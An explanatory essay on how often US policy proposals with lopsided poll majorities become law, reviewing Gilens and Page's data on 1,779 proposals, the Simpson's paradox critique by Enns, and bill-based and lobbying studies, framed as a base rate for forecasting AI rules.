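# How often lopsided poll majorities become law, and what that predicts for AI rules

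## What counts as a lopsided majority and as becoming law

Opinion polls in the United States regularly find that seven or eight people in ten favor some proposed law, but many of those proposals never pass. Political scientists have studied the link between opinion and policy since the 1960s, first by comparing the votes of members of Congress with the views of their districts, and later by comparing individual survey questions with what the government later did. Polls since 2023 have found majorities of this size for many proposed rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and the research on earlier majorities can help forecast whether those rules will become law.

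Proposals with lopsided public support often fail. The best-known federal data cover 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. Of those with about 80 percent support, about 43 percent became policy.

A lopsided majority is a poll result in which about 70 percent or more of respondents favor a proposal, though this cut-off is a convention and researchers set it differently. The adoption rate is the share of proposals in a sample that became policy within a stated time. If 12 of 40 popular proposals pass within four years, the four-year adoption rate is 30 percent. A forecaster who takes that 30 percent as the starting point for a new proposal is using it as a base rate. The 40 old proposals are the reference class, the set of past proposals that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new one. For a bill on AI testing, one forecaster might choose every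 consumer-safety proposal since 1980 and another only those that put duties on a single industry, and their base rates could be quite different.

### Responsiveness without congruence

Responsiveness is the degree to which proposals with more public support are more likely to be adopted. If proposals with 80 percent support pass twice as often as proposals with 40 percent, the system is responsive. Congruence means that the policy in force at a given date matches what the majority wants at that date. A state that bans a practice most of its residents want banned is congruent on that issue.

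John Matsusaka, who studies direct democracy at the University of Southern California, defines congruence and responsiveness mathematically. In Matsusaka (2025), *Yₙ* is what legislator *n* does and *Yₙ\** is what the legislator's constituents would prefer. Congruence is a function of *Yₙ* − *Yₙ\** that is largest when the two are equal and falls as they move apart. Responsiveness is the slope β in the regression *Yₙ* = α + β*Yₙ\** + *eₙ*, where α is a constant and *eₙ* is everything else that affects the legislator. If legislators ignored their constituents, β would be zero.

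The same regression works for proposals, with the chance of passage as the outcome and the share of the public in favor as the predictor. Suppose a legislature faces 400 proposals, 100 at each of four levels of support. Each proposal's chance of passage is 5 percent plus 0.4 times its support, so α is 0.05 and β is 0.4.

| Public support | Proposals | Became law | Outcome matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
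| 20% | 100 | 13 | 87 |
| 40% | 100 | 21 | 79 |
| 60% | 100 | 29 | 29 |
| 80% | 100 | 37 | 37 |
| All | 400 | 100 | 232 |

This invented legislature is responsive, since the most popular proposals pass almost three times as often as the least popular. But only 66 of the 200 proposals that a majority wanted became law, and even unanimous support would raise the chance of passage to no more than 45 percent. The low constant produces what political scientists call status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to leave policy as it is, whatever the majority wants. For example, 63 of the 100 proposals with 80 percent support failed.

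Outcomes still matched the majority in 232 of the 400 cases, or 58 percent, mostly because the legislature rejected unpopular proposals. A legislature that decided everything by coin toss would match the majority only 50 percent of the time. Its β would be zero, yet it would pass half of the popular proposals, compared with a third in the responsive legislature. An adoption rate alone is therefore not evidence that opinion made a difference.

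Matsusaka's *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy* compared opinion and policy on ten issues in all 50 states and found that states had the policy the majority favored 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. Because the 59 percent includes every case in which the majority was content with existing law, it doesn't measure the chance that a new and popular proposal will become law.

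### What responsiveness asks of the public and of politicians

In April 2026 the *Journal of Public Policy* published an exchange on why policy follows public opinion as much or as little as it does. In the lead essay, *On Policy Responsiveness*, Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, divides the conditions for responsiveness into a demand side and a supply side.

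On the demand side, people need to have preferences about a policy, know roughly what the government already does, and let both affect how they judge politicians. Each condition holds only in part. A poll records a yes or no to one version of a policy, so a person who supports a $12 minimum wage may prefer $15, or $11. Many surveys offer no "don't know" option, which pushes some people to guess. Votes depend on a great deal besides policy, so politicians may lose few votes by ignoring a majority. Much depends on salience, the attention the public and the press give an issue compared with other issues. Abortion had high salience in the 2022 congressional elections, while most regulatory questions had very little.

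For policy to follow opinion, politicians have to perceive opinion correctly, have some reason to follow it, and be able to act. Money and agenda time are limited, and in the American system several bodies must agree. Wlezien concludes that policy does respond to opinion, but mostly on highly salient issues and at a general level. Ryan (2026), introducing the exchange in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, summarizes this as a surprising amount of congruence. That is a stronger claim than Wlezien's essay makes, since the essay says researchers have yet to determine exactly how well policy matches preferences.

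Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, used referendums to measure what voters in each legislative district thought of particular laws, then compared the results with how the district's legislator had voted. The sample has 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten states. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's view, the legislator voted with ideology 72 percent of the time. Close elections, the prospect of running again and media attention made no reliable difference. If that holds generally, legislators agree with voters mostly because voters elected someone like-minded, and a lopsided majority will do little to move a legislator whose ideology runs against it. The result on media attention fits poorly with Wlezien's emphasis on salience, though laws that reach a referendum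 may all be prominent enough to hide the effect. Since opponents had challenged every law in the sample, Matsusaka expects the 66 percent to understate agreement on laws in general.

The main reply to Wlezien came from Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and an empirical political scientist. Wlezien had written that, given all these conditions, it may be surprising to observe any representation at all, and they asked what it would be surprising compared to. They argue that zero is the wrong benchmark because voters and representatives will agree on some things simply because they share views. Full congruence is also wrong, since a majority may want to strip a minority of its rights or may be acting on false information. Political theory does not give a correct percentage. They propose to judge a system partly by whether officials give citizens' views a fair hearing, which they call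 "uptake", and partly by comparison with other countries, periods and policy areas. Uptake has little bearing on a forecast, but comparison applies directly. A 43 percent adoption rate for proposals with 80 percent support becomes informative when compared with the rates for proposals with 50 or 20 percent support.

Critics also ask whether average results conceal a system that serves the rich. Wlezien addresses this in an appendix, using the same 1,779 federal proposals. Majorities of middle-income and high-income Americans agreed on more than 90 percent of them. Among the rest, 36 percent of the proposals that only a high-income majority supported passed, compared with 26 percent of those that only a middle-income majority supported. This advantage matters less for lopsided majorities than for close ones, because the average gap in support between the two groups was under six points. When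 overall support is 80 percent, a gap of that size leaves both groups far above half.

### The path of a bill

Even members of Congress who know what the public wants and agree with it have to get a bill past a series of veto points, which are steps where someone can stop it. A committee chair, for example, can stop a bill by never scheduling a hearing on it.

A popular federal bill usually starts in a House or Senate committee, and most bills go no further. If the committee approves it, the chamber's leaders decide whether it gets time on the floor. The House can then pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, throughout the years that the main data sets cover, ending debate on most bills took 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 could block a bill by keeping debate open, which is called a filibuster. Certain budget bills avoid this threshold through a procedure called reconciliation. The other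 chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. A bill that doesn't become law within the two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors must start again.

A popular bill can still fail because it must clear several steps. A bill with an 80 percent chance at each of five independent steps clears them all about 33 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, because a bill that passes one chamber easily tends to have support in the other, so the actual chance is higher. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) makes the general point that because a change needs approval from subcommittees in both chambers, a House majority and a Senate supermajority, the threshold of public support at which it becomes likely should be well above 50 percent. He adds that interest-group alignment, the balance of organized groups for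 and against a proposal, can lower that threshold, so a change backed by powerful groups may need only modest public support.

Bills face fewer hurdles in most states than in Congress. Nearly all states have two chambers and a governor, much like the federal system, but most have no equivalent of the 60-vote threshold, so a party that holds both chambers and the governorship can pass what it wants. That party's bills may still lack majority support. Seifter (2021) argues in *Countermajoritarian Legislatures* that the legislature is typically a state's least majoritarian branch. Governors have to win statewide, but in the vast majority of states, a party with clearly or probably less than half the statewide vote has controlled the legislature at some point in recent memory.

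About half the states also allow ballot initiatives, which remove veto points for a popular proposal by letting supporters collect signatures and put it to a statewide vote without going through the legislature. In Matsusaka's ten-issue comparison, congruence was about 17 to 19 percent higher in states that allow initiatives. Twenty-three states have the veto referendum, which adds a veto point by letting citizens challenge a law after the governor has signed it. In California, opponents have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

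Congress can undo any of these state victories through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. For example, a national privacy statute could bar states from enforcing stricter privacy rules. A proposal can therefore become law in several states and later lose effect in all of them at once.

### Three choices behind a base rate

The share of popular proposals that become law depends on which proposals we count, how long we wait, and whether we count a diluted law as passage. Reasonable people make these choices differently, which can change the result by a factor of two.

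The choice of proposals affects the results. A sample drawn from polls contains only issues that someone thought worth polling. Matsusaka suggests that these are more controversial than routine legislation, so policy should match opinion less often on them. A sample drawn from bills includes many measures that few people outside the legislature have heard of, and for which no measure of public support exists. Including majorities that want to keep the law as it is also affects the results. Status quo bias works in their favor, so mixing them with majorities that want change makes the public look more successful at changing the law than it is.

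Waiting longer can only raise the share of proposals that have passed at some point, since a bill that fails in one Congress may pass three Congresses later. A four-year rate and a twenty-year rate for the same proposals therefore measure different things, and converting one into the other requires assumptions.

Diluted laws are the hardest to classify by rule. Suppose that 80 percent of the public wants independent testing of some product, and Congress passes a law that requires manufacturers to publish the results of their own tests. Coders could disagree about whether this counts as adoption, depending on how strict they are. Poll results can't settle this, because poll questions usually cover the idea of a law and omit details that may matter to voters. Matsusaka prefers referendum results for this reason, and notes that early polls on ballot measures are unreliable guides to the final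 vote. Voters can also repeal a law after the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. They repealed 15 of the 33 state laws in his referendum sample and upheld the other 18. Wlezien adds that governments may carry out something quite different from what they decided, so a law can stay on the books with little effect.

These decisions can change the measured rate. In the earlier example, 12 of the 40 popular proposals passed within four years, or 30 percent. If four of the 12 were diluted versions, a coder who excludes them gets 20 percent. If another six pass over the following six years, a coder who includes diluted versions and counts the full decade gets 45 percent.

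## How 1,779 proposed federal policies fared, 1981 to 2002

Early studies counted how often policy matched public opinion. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, 1983) found that when public opinion shifted, federal policy moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Alan Monroe (1979) found that the government did what majorities told pollsters they wanted in roughly two-thirds of cases. When Monroe repeated the study for 1980 to 1993, the share fell to a little over half.

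These figures are not comparable with the 43 percent adoption rate for proposals with 80 percent support. Monroe counted a match whenever policy agreed with the majority, including when the majority wanted no change and policy stayed the same. Page and Shapiro counted a match when policy moved even slightly in the same direction as public opinion.

### How Gilens built the data

The 43 percent figure comes from a data set that Martin Gilens, then at Princeton, assembled over many years with a large team of research assistants. He published the first results in *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005) and a fuller account in *Affluence and Influence*. The best-known analysis is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which he wrote with Benjamin Page.

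The team searched the archives of national surveys for questions asked between 1981 and 2002 and kept those that met four conditions. Respondents had to choose between favoring and opposing. The question had to name a specific policy, so asking whether the government should do more about crime would not qualify. The policy had to be one for the federal government to decide. The wording could not be conditional, which ruled out questions such as whether people would favor a tax cut if it increased the deficit. That left 1,923 questions.

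Gilens then dropped questions that lacked a breakdown of answers by income, questions about constitutional amendments and Supreme Court rulings, which follow different procedures, and questions where the government had done only part of what the question described. That left 1,779 proposals, of which the government adopted 33 percent. Leaving out partly adopted policies is one way of handling diluted laws, and it has little effect on the overall rate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the data in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017) and counted 84 such policies. Adding all 84 as adoptions would raise the rate to 36 percent, and adding them all as failures would lower it to just under 32 percent.

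Gilens wanted to compare income groups, but the polls used different income brackets. For each question, he therefore used a logistic regression on income percentile and its square to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In 2012 those percentiles corresponded to household incomes of about $12,200, $51,000 and $146,000. Gilens treats the 50th percentile as the average citizen and calls people at the 90th "affluent".

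The team used news reports, government data, *Congressional Quarterly* publications and academic papers to determine whether the government adopted each change within four years of the poll. Most of the adoptions came within two years, so a proposal that has already been popular for two years without passing is less likely to pass in the next two. If 43 of 100 proposals pass within four years and 30 of those pass in the first two, then 13 of the remaining 70, or 19 percent, pass in the next two.

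Gilens also needed to know which organized groups had taken sides. He started with the lists of powerful lobbies that *Fortune* magazine published as its "Power 25" and added ten industries with very high lobbying expenditures, which made 43 groups. For each proposal, the team judged whether each group that had taken a position favored or opposed it, and whether it did so strongly or only somewhat. The interest-group alignment index combines these judgments:

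alignment = ln(*SF* + 0.5 × *WF* + 1) − ln(*SO* + 0.5 × *WO* + 1)

Here *SF* and *SO* are the numbers of groups strongly in favor and strongly opposed, *WF* and *WO* are the numbers somewhat in favor and somewhat opposed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms give each additional group less weight than the one before. A second strong supporter raises the index by 0.41, while an eleventh raises it by 0.09. A proposal with five strong opponents and no supporters scores about −1.8.

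The index is crude because it ignores how much money or effort each group put in. Gilens and Page defend it by pointing to 98 lobbying fights that a team led by Frank Baumgartner studied, where a similar count of powerful groups had a correlation of 0.73 with a much fuller measure of resources. The index also gives the same score, zero, to a fierce, evenly matched fight and to an issue that no lobby cares about. No group on the list took a position on 422 of the proposals, almost a quarter of the total.

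### What became of the proposals

An earlier draft by Branham and colleagues breaks down the outcomes by which income groups had majorities in favor. The table combines those counts with the two rates Gilens and Page report for the public as a whole.

| Proposals | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|
| All 1,779 | 33% |
| Majorities of poor, middle-income and affluent people all opposed (546) | 24% |
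| Majorities of all three in favor (881) | 40% |
| Narrow majority of the public in favor | about 30% |
| 80 percent of the public in favor | about 43% |

Proposals with more public support were adopted more often, but the difference was modest. Almost a quarter of the proposals that every income group opposed became policy, and even 80 percent support did not quite double that rate.

The same counts help explain the older findings. A majority of middle-income people favored 1,056 of the proposals, and the government adopted 405, or 38 percent. A majority opposed the other 723, and the government did not adopt 540, or 75 percent. Policy therefore agreed with the middle-income majority in 945 of 1,779 cases, or 53 percent, close to what Monroe found for an overlapping period. In most of those 945 cases, the majority opposed a change and the government did not make it.

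Gilens and Page estimated how the chance of adoption varied with the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. They varied one factor at a time and held the others neutral, at 50 percent support among citizens and zero on the interest-group alignment index. A proposal had an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favored it and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. The chance was 16 percent when five groups were strongly opposed and none was in favor, and 47 percent when groups were strongly favorable.

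Even when both the affluent and the interest groups strongly supported a policy, it was adopted only 56 percent of the time. The policies that failed despite this support included tax cuts, more spending on schools, and proposals under President Clinton to add a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. A policy counts as a failure in these data if it was not adopted within four years, so the Clinton proposals count as failures even though Congress added a drug benefit in 2003.

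Interest groups opposed change more often than they supported it. At least one group took a position on 1,357 of the proposals. Most of the groups involved were opposed in 55 percent of those cases and in favor in 36 percent. The index of group alignment was also almost uncorrelated with what average citizens wanted (0.04). A poll showing 80 percent support therefore gives a forecaster practically no information about which way the lobbies lean, and the forecaster needs to check their positions separately.

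Gilens and Page also split the index in two. One part covered unions and membership organizations such as the National Rifle Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. The other covered business and professional groups. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical issue. Individual groups of the two kinds seemed about equally influential.

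In the full model, the views of average citizens, the views of the affluent and the positions of 43 lobbies together account for only about 7 percent of the variation in what passed (R-squared = 0.074).

### Whether average citizens have any influence

The figures above describe what happened to the proposals. Gilens and Page's article became famous for its causal claim that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on federal policy.

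When Gilens and Page used each group's preferences alone to predict whether a policy was adopted, the relationship was positive for all three groups, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three groups in the same model, the coefficients fell slightly for the affluent and interest groups, to 0.76 and 0.56, but to 0.03 for average citizens. Gilens and Page interpret this to mean that average citizens often get what they want, but only because the affluent usually want it too.

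The estimated preferences of middle-income and affluent people are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 1,779 questions, so there are few cases where a statistical model can distinguish which group the government followed. Gilens and Page attribute part of that correlation to shared error. Both estimates for a question come from the same survey, so an unrepresentative sample or a leading question shifts both in the same direction. Correcting for this lowers the correlation to 0.78, and the near-zero coefficient for average citizens comes from the corrected model.

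A critic argued in 2015 that this method could overlook real influence. In the critic's artificial data, average citizens had a substantial effect, with a coefficient of 0.41, but the method still estimated the effect as close to zero in more than 20 percent of the runs. Gilens replied in 2016 that two steps in the simulation were at fault. It kept only about 5 percent of the artificial data sets, favoring those in which citizens' influence happened to look weak, and it shrank the effect by converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no. Without these steps, near-zero estimates turned up in fewer than 1 percent of the runs.

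That reply deals with the simulation, but the result still depends on the size of the correction, which nobody can observe directly.

Branham and colleagues looked for proposals that most middle-income people favored and most affluent people opposed, or the reverse, rather than running a regression. The two majorities agreed on 89.6 percent of proposals, slightly less than Wlezien's essay reports, and disagreed on 185. The affluent got the outcome they wanted on 98 of those 185 and the middle on 87, a split of 53 to 47 percent that could easily be chance. Among the 101 disagreements with a gap of at least ten percentage points, the affluent prevailed on 56 and the middle on 45.

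Most of these victories went to the side that opposed the change. The government adopted 60 of the 185 disputed proposals, about the same share as in the whole data set, and did not adopt the other 125. Status quo bias therefore explains much of the near-even score. The affluent did better at getting new policies adopted, as the adoption rates in Wlezien's essay suggested, but over 22 years they won on only 11 more proposals than the middle.

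Gilens and Page don't think this kind of evidence answers their claims. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, proposed that people in the middle tolerate their situation because policy matches their wishes about as often as it matches those of the affluent. Gilens responded in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that a group can get the policies it wants without having any influence over them. In May 2016, Gilens and Page replied to their critics on the political science site Good Authority, where they maintained that none of the objections undermined their central claims.

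The distinction is sound, and a near-even record of wins can't show who has influence. But the distinction also weakens their own case, because if the two groups agree nine times in ten, it is hard to find evidence that either one has influence.

### Simpson's paradox in the preference gaps

Gilens also separated the groups by looking only at proposals with a "preference gap", where the two groups' support differed by more than ten points. The results seemed to confirm the regression. The poor and the affluent differed this much on 723 proposals. Among these, proposals with more support from the affluent were more likely to be adopted (a coefficient of 0.46), while more support from the poor made no difference (0.02).

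Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the restriction produced this contrast through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Three features of the data cause the paradox here.

The data restricted to proposals on which support among the affluent and the poor differed by more than ten points have three features. First, they contain two sets of proposals that sit at different places on the scale of support. If the affluent are more supportive, their support must be above 10 percent and support among the poor must be below 90 percent. If the poor are more supportive, the limits swap. Second, the sets are unequal in size because the affluent were more often the more supportive group. Third, proposals that the affluent liked better were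 more likely to be adopted at any given level of support.

An invented example with 400 proposals shows the effect.

| Keener group | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 30% | 50% | 100 | 30 |
| Affluent | 50% | 70% | 100 | 38 |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 100 | 22 |
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 100 | 30 |

Within each pile, 20 more points of support from the poor go with eight more adoptions. When the piles are combined, this relationship disappears. The adoption rate is 30 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favor (at 50 percent, 60 of 200 proposals were adopted). As support from the affluent increases, the adoption rate for the same proposals rises from 22 to 30 to 38 percent. An analyst who looked only at the combined data would conclude that lawmakers listen to the affluent and ignore the poor.

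Enns tested whether this could account for the real result. He generated 1,000 artificial data sets with the same features as the real one, but in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, and applied the preference-gap method to them. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. He then added a variable to the real data marking which group supported each policy more, which removes the paradox, and the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. Trimming the two piles until they covered the same range of support in the same proportions also eliminated the near-zero estimate for the poor.

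Enns adds that the preference-gap method leads to strange conclusions about other groups. It implies that federal policy ignored women, or even moved against their wishes, and that for two decades policy did not respond to Democrats or independents.

Enns shows that the data also can't establish that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. When he generated data in which only the affluent had influence, the corrected method still found a positive effect for the poor. The preferences of the poor and the affluent have a correlation of 0.84, and those of the middle and the affluent 0.94, so one group's views will predict outcomes that another group's views caused. The invented table is ambiguous in the same way. Its numbers fit a legislature that gives both groups equal weight but is, for some other reason, eight points more likely to adopt what the affluent prefer. They fit equally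 well a legislature that ignores the poor, where the chance of adoption is 10 percent plus 0.4 times affluent support.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, pressed Enns about that other reason on his blog, in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"* (2026). Gelman asked whether, if proposals are more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than others do, that isn't roughly what people mean when they say the rich have more power. Enns replied that it isn't clearly an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor favored a $700 million cut in Medicare spending. The pattern made such a cut more likely to pass, although more than 80 percent of the affluent did not favor it. He also doubted that politicians know, or care, how far apart two income groups are on a proposal. A third factor, such as the agenda of business lobbies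 or very wealthy donors, might better explain why these proposals pass.

Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. The data can't settle the disagreement about the rich, because they don't measure the rich separately. Enns notes that a household at the 90th percentile could be two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page acknowledged that their affluent respondents were "neither very rich nor very elite", but expected the truly wealthy to have similar views and more power.

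Enns's positive finding is about the public as a whole, whose preferences differ enough from those of interest groups for a regression to separate the two. His model predicts adoption from public support and the positions of mass-based and business groups, each scaled from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. The logistic coefficients are 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. The gap between the public and business is within the margin of error. Moving a predictor across its whole range multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22 for the public, 11 for business groups and 3 for mass-based groups, although few real proposals are near the extremes.

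This is good evidence that public support predicts adoption after allowing for the lobbies' positions. It is weaker evidence that politicians respond to ordinary people, because the affluent are part of the general public and their opinions correlate at 0.95 with those of the public as a whole. Enns says we can't know whether his model is the true one. The finding about organized groups has held up better than the finding about average citizens. Groups matter in the original regressions and in Enns's model, and they are the only reliable predictor when Branham and colleagues rerun the regression on the 185 proposals on which middle-income and affluent people disagreed.

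### What the 43 percent figure can support

The dispute about influence doesn't affect the 43 percent figure, which is simply the share of popular proposals that became policy. Calculating it doesn't require separating income groups or correcting for shared survey error. Neither side has objected to how Gilens's team recorded outcomes in general, and Enns reports that essentially all of the published numbers replicate. The figure also changes little with the choice of income group. The adoption rate was 47 percent for proposals that at least 80 percent of middle-income people favored, and 52 percent for those that at least 80 percent of the affluent favored. A forecaster can use the 43 percent figure as a base rate without deciding why the other 57 percent failed.

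The 43 percent figure is less precise than it looks. Only about 15 percent of all proposals, some 270 questions, had affluent support below 20 percent or above 80 percent. If the figure is based on 150 separate proposals, chance alone would give a range of about 35 to 51 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because pollsters often asked about the same thing several times. For example, at least nine questions concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate adoption although there was only one agreement.

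The data's age is a more serious limit, because the newest questions date from 2002 and the last outcomes from 2006. Republicans held the presidency for 14 of the 22 years, and Branham and colleagues expect that data from later years could change the results on which income groups win. The overall adoption rate could also change, since it depends on how readily Congress passes laws. Another version of the data covers 1964 to 2006, but it mostly adds earlier years.

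The mix of proposals also makes it harder to compare them with any particular bill, because some did not need an act of Congress. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, decided whether to allow the abortion pill RU-486. An agency or a president can often act without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, so the adoption rate for proposals that require a new statute may well be lower than 43 percent.

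Gilens included proposals whether or not Congress considered them, and Gilens and Page can't tell which failed proposals Congress rejected and which it never took up. The adoption rate could be higher for proposals that already have sponsors and a committee hearing, although samples drawn from bills also have gaps.

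## Studies that start from bills and lobbying fights

The 43 percent adoption rate is based on poll questions, and pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news. Congress also deals with many other issues. The sociologist Paul Burstein begins *Introduction* (2014), the first chapter of his book on Congress, with the bills that House members introduced on January 3, 1989. One would have created national health insurance, and another would have had the Secretary of the Interior buy land next to the Andrew Johnson historic site in Greeneville, Tennessee. Pollsters have asked about national health insurance for decades but have little reason to ask about the land.

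An adoption rate computed from polls won't hold for bills in general if polled proposals are more or less likely to pass than the rest, which is called the selection problem. Suppose that 400 proposals would each have 80 percent support if anyone asked. Pollsters ask about 100 of them, and 43 of those pass. Of the other 300, 30 pass. The adoption rate is then 43 percent among the polled proposals and 18 percent among all 400.

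Researchers disagree about whether studies based on polls overstate or understate how closely policy follows opinion. In a later chapter, *Public Opinion* (2014), Burstein recounts how Benjamin Page, who had long argued that opinion strongly affects policy, came to believe that key studies had overstated the effect. Polls concentrate on issues the public cares about, where voters are most likely to hold officials to account, so officials are most likely to do what voters want. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025), a study of 103 prominent bills, offers the opposite guess. Pollsters rarely ask about settled laws, such as nutrition labels on food, or about unpopular ideas that no member will sponsor. Congress leaves both alone, which is what most people want.

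Both views could be right, because Page is concerned with responsiveness and the 2025 study measures congruence. Neither shows how often a popular change becomes law when nobody has polled on it.

### The share of bills that become law

In the 101st Congress (1989 and 1990), members introduced 5,977 public bills in the House and 3,271 in the Senate. Of these 9,248 bills, 650 became law, or 7 percent. Only 11 of the 433 House bills introduced on the first day became law. The overall rate had fallen to less than 2 percent by the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), when members introduced more than 15,000 bills and 274 became law.

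These rates make Congress look less productive than it is, partly because members introduce the same idea many times. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Bauldry and Froese (2005) therefore count policy proposals instead of bills, defining a proposal as a set of identical or nearly identical bills introduced in one or more Congresses. If an idea has a House bill and a Senate bill in each of five Congresses, and the last House bill becomes law, they count one successful proposal rather than one success in ten bills.

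Counting bills also misses ideas that pass inside other bills. Congressional leaders often fold smaller measures into a spending bill or the annual defense bill, and the smaller measures then look like failures. How much this changes the success rate depends on how closely two texts must match to count as the same measure, but no plausible correction brings the rate near 43 percent. Even if each of the 274 laws of the 118th Congress had absorbed five other bills, only about one bill in ten would have succeeded.

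### Opinion on issues that pollsters did not choose

In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, Burstein addressed the selection problem by sampling proposals first and looking for polls afterwards. He used a stratified random sample of 60 proposals that were before the 101st Congress. For each one, he recorded how much attention it drew, whether any opinion data existed and whether Congress enacted the proposal. He also traced the lobbying and collective action on each side.

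Burstein found that Congress does sometimes give people the policies they favor, mostly on the handful of issues they notice. On most proposals, there was so little political activity, including by organized interests, that it hardly mattered. He concludes that politics may be more a struggle for attention than a battle between the public and organized interests. He published an earlier version of the opinion chapter as *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High*.

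The sample has only 60 proposals, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Proposals without polls cannot be used to measure the effect of opinion. All the proposals come from a single Congress, when George H. W. Bush was president and Democrats held both chambers.

*Democracy's Denominator* (Barabas 2016) covers hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000. The denominator is the set of issues over which a researcher calculates responsiveness. Across these issues, public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes, and on highly salient issues that drew media attention, more popular policies were less likely to prevail. Barabas then returned to published work to compare starting with survey questions and following the policy against starting with the legislative agenda and looking for surveys. The two procedures gave different results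 on responsiveness. He also found that surveys often contain no question about the concrete options before the government.

Barabas's challenge to the Gilens data is stronger than Burstein's, because it casts doubt on whether passage rates rise with public support, as well as on the rates themselves. The Gilens data and the reanalysis by Enns both show popular proposals passing more often, but both start from survey questions. If Barabas is right, lopsided majorities may have a smaller advantage, or none, when the list of issues comes from Congress.

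Burstein and Barabas also disagree about salient issues. Burstein finds that attention lets the public get its way, while Barabas finds that opinion and policy diverge on these issues. The 103 bills in *Collective Representation in Congress* suggest a reason for the disagreement. Each year from 2006 to 2022, a large national survey asked tens of thousands of people about five to seven of the most important bills before Congress. The questions described particular bills, which avoids some of the vagueness of ordinary media polls. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55 percent of the bills, close to the 53 percent in the Gilens data, and most of the mismatches were popular bills that failed.

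Bills with more public support were more likely to pass the House, but not the Senate. Senate passage depended on how far apart Democratic and Republican voters were on the issue. Nearly half of the bills never received a roll-call vote in a chamber that needed to pass them, in most cases the Senate. Issues that divide the parties draw both press coverage and filibusters, so a bill can get heavy attention and still fail even when most people favor it. This may partly explain what Barabas found, although the period he studied ended in 2000, before the parties were as far apart as they are now.

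### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, started from lobbying rather than from polls or bills. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active organizations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the rates that Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, pays for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for about four years.

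| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had changed on 31 percent of the issues after two years and on 41 percent after four. Of the 68 issues on which policy had not changed after two years, only 10 saw a change in the next two. When policy did change, the change was usually large. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of a popular proposal who fear that Congress will dilute it, though the coding measures how much the advocates of change got, not what the public had asked for.

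The 41 percent is close to the 43 percent only by coincidence. Baumgartner and his team did not measure public support, and they counted policy changes in any direction. Their figure includes both the phase-out of the estate tax and a new drug benefit for older people. It leaves out hopeless causes, because lobbyists seldom spend time on them.

One of the 58 failures was a popular proposal that nobody organized against. In 1999 telephone companies set out to end a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups joined them, including consumer organizations. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and put it off until the session was nearly over. Supporters then tried to attach the repeal to a Treasury spending bill, which President Clinton vetoed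 for other reasons. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus was gone, and the repeal died in committee.

More than 40 percent of the sides in the study said a lack of interest, attention or support was holding them back. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the two-year period the researchers first studied and continued after it.

### How much money predicted

Baumgartner and colleagues grouped the advocates on each issue into sides that wanted the same outcome, and asked whether the side with more resources won. On issues where they could compare lobbying spending, the bigger spender won 52 percent of the time. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time. They compared eight resources in all, including former officials on the payroll and allies in high office, and none gave a result reliably different from chance.

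One explanation is that a strong push for change brings out strong opponents, so the sides had roughly equal means on most issues. A second is that rich and poor groups joined forces, as the phone companies and consumer organizations did, and all members of a side win or lose together. A third is that existing law already reflects earlier victories by the rich. Banks that have shaped the student loan program for years need only prevent change. The lack of a link between money and the outcome of this year's fight is therefore weak evidence about who has power overall.

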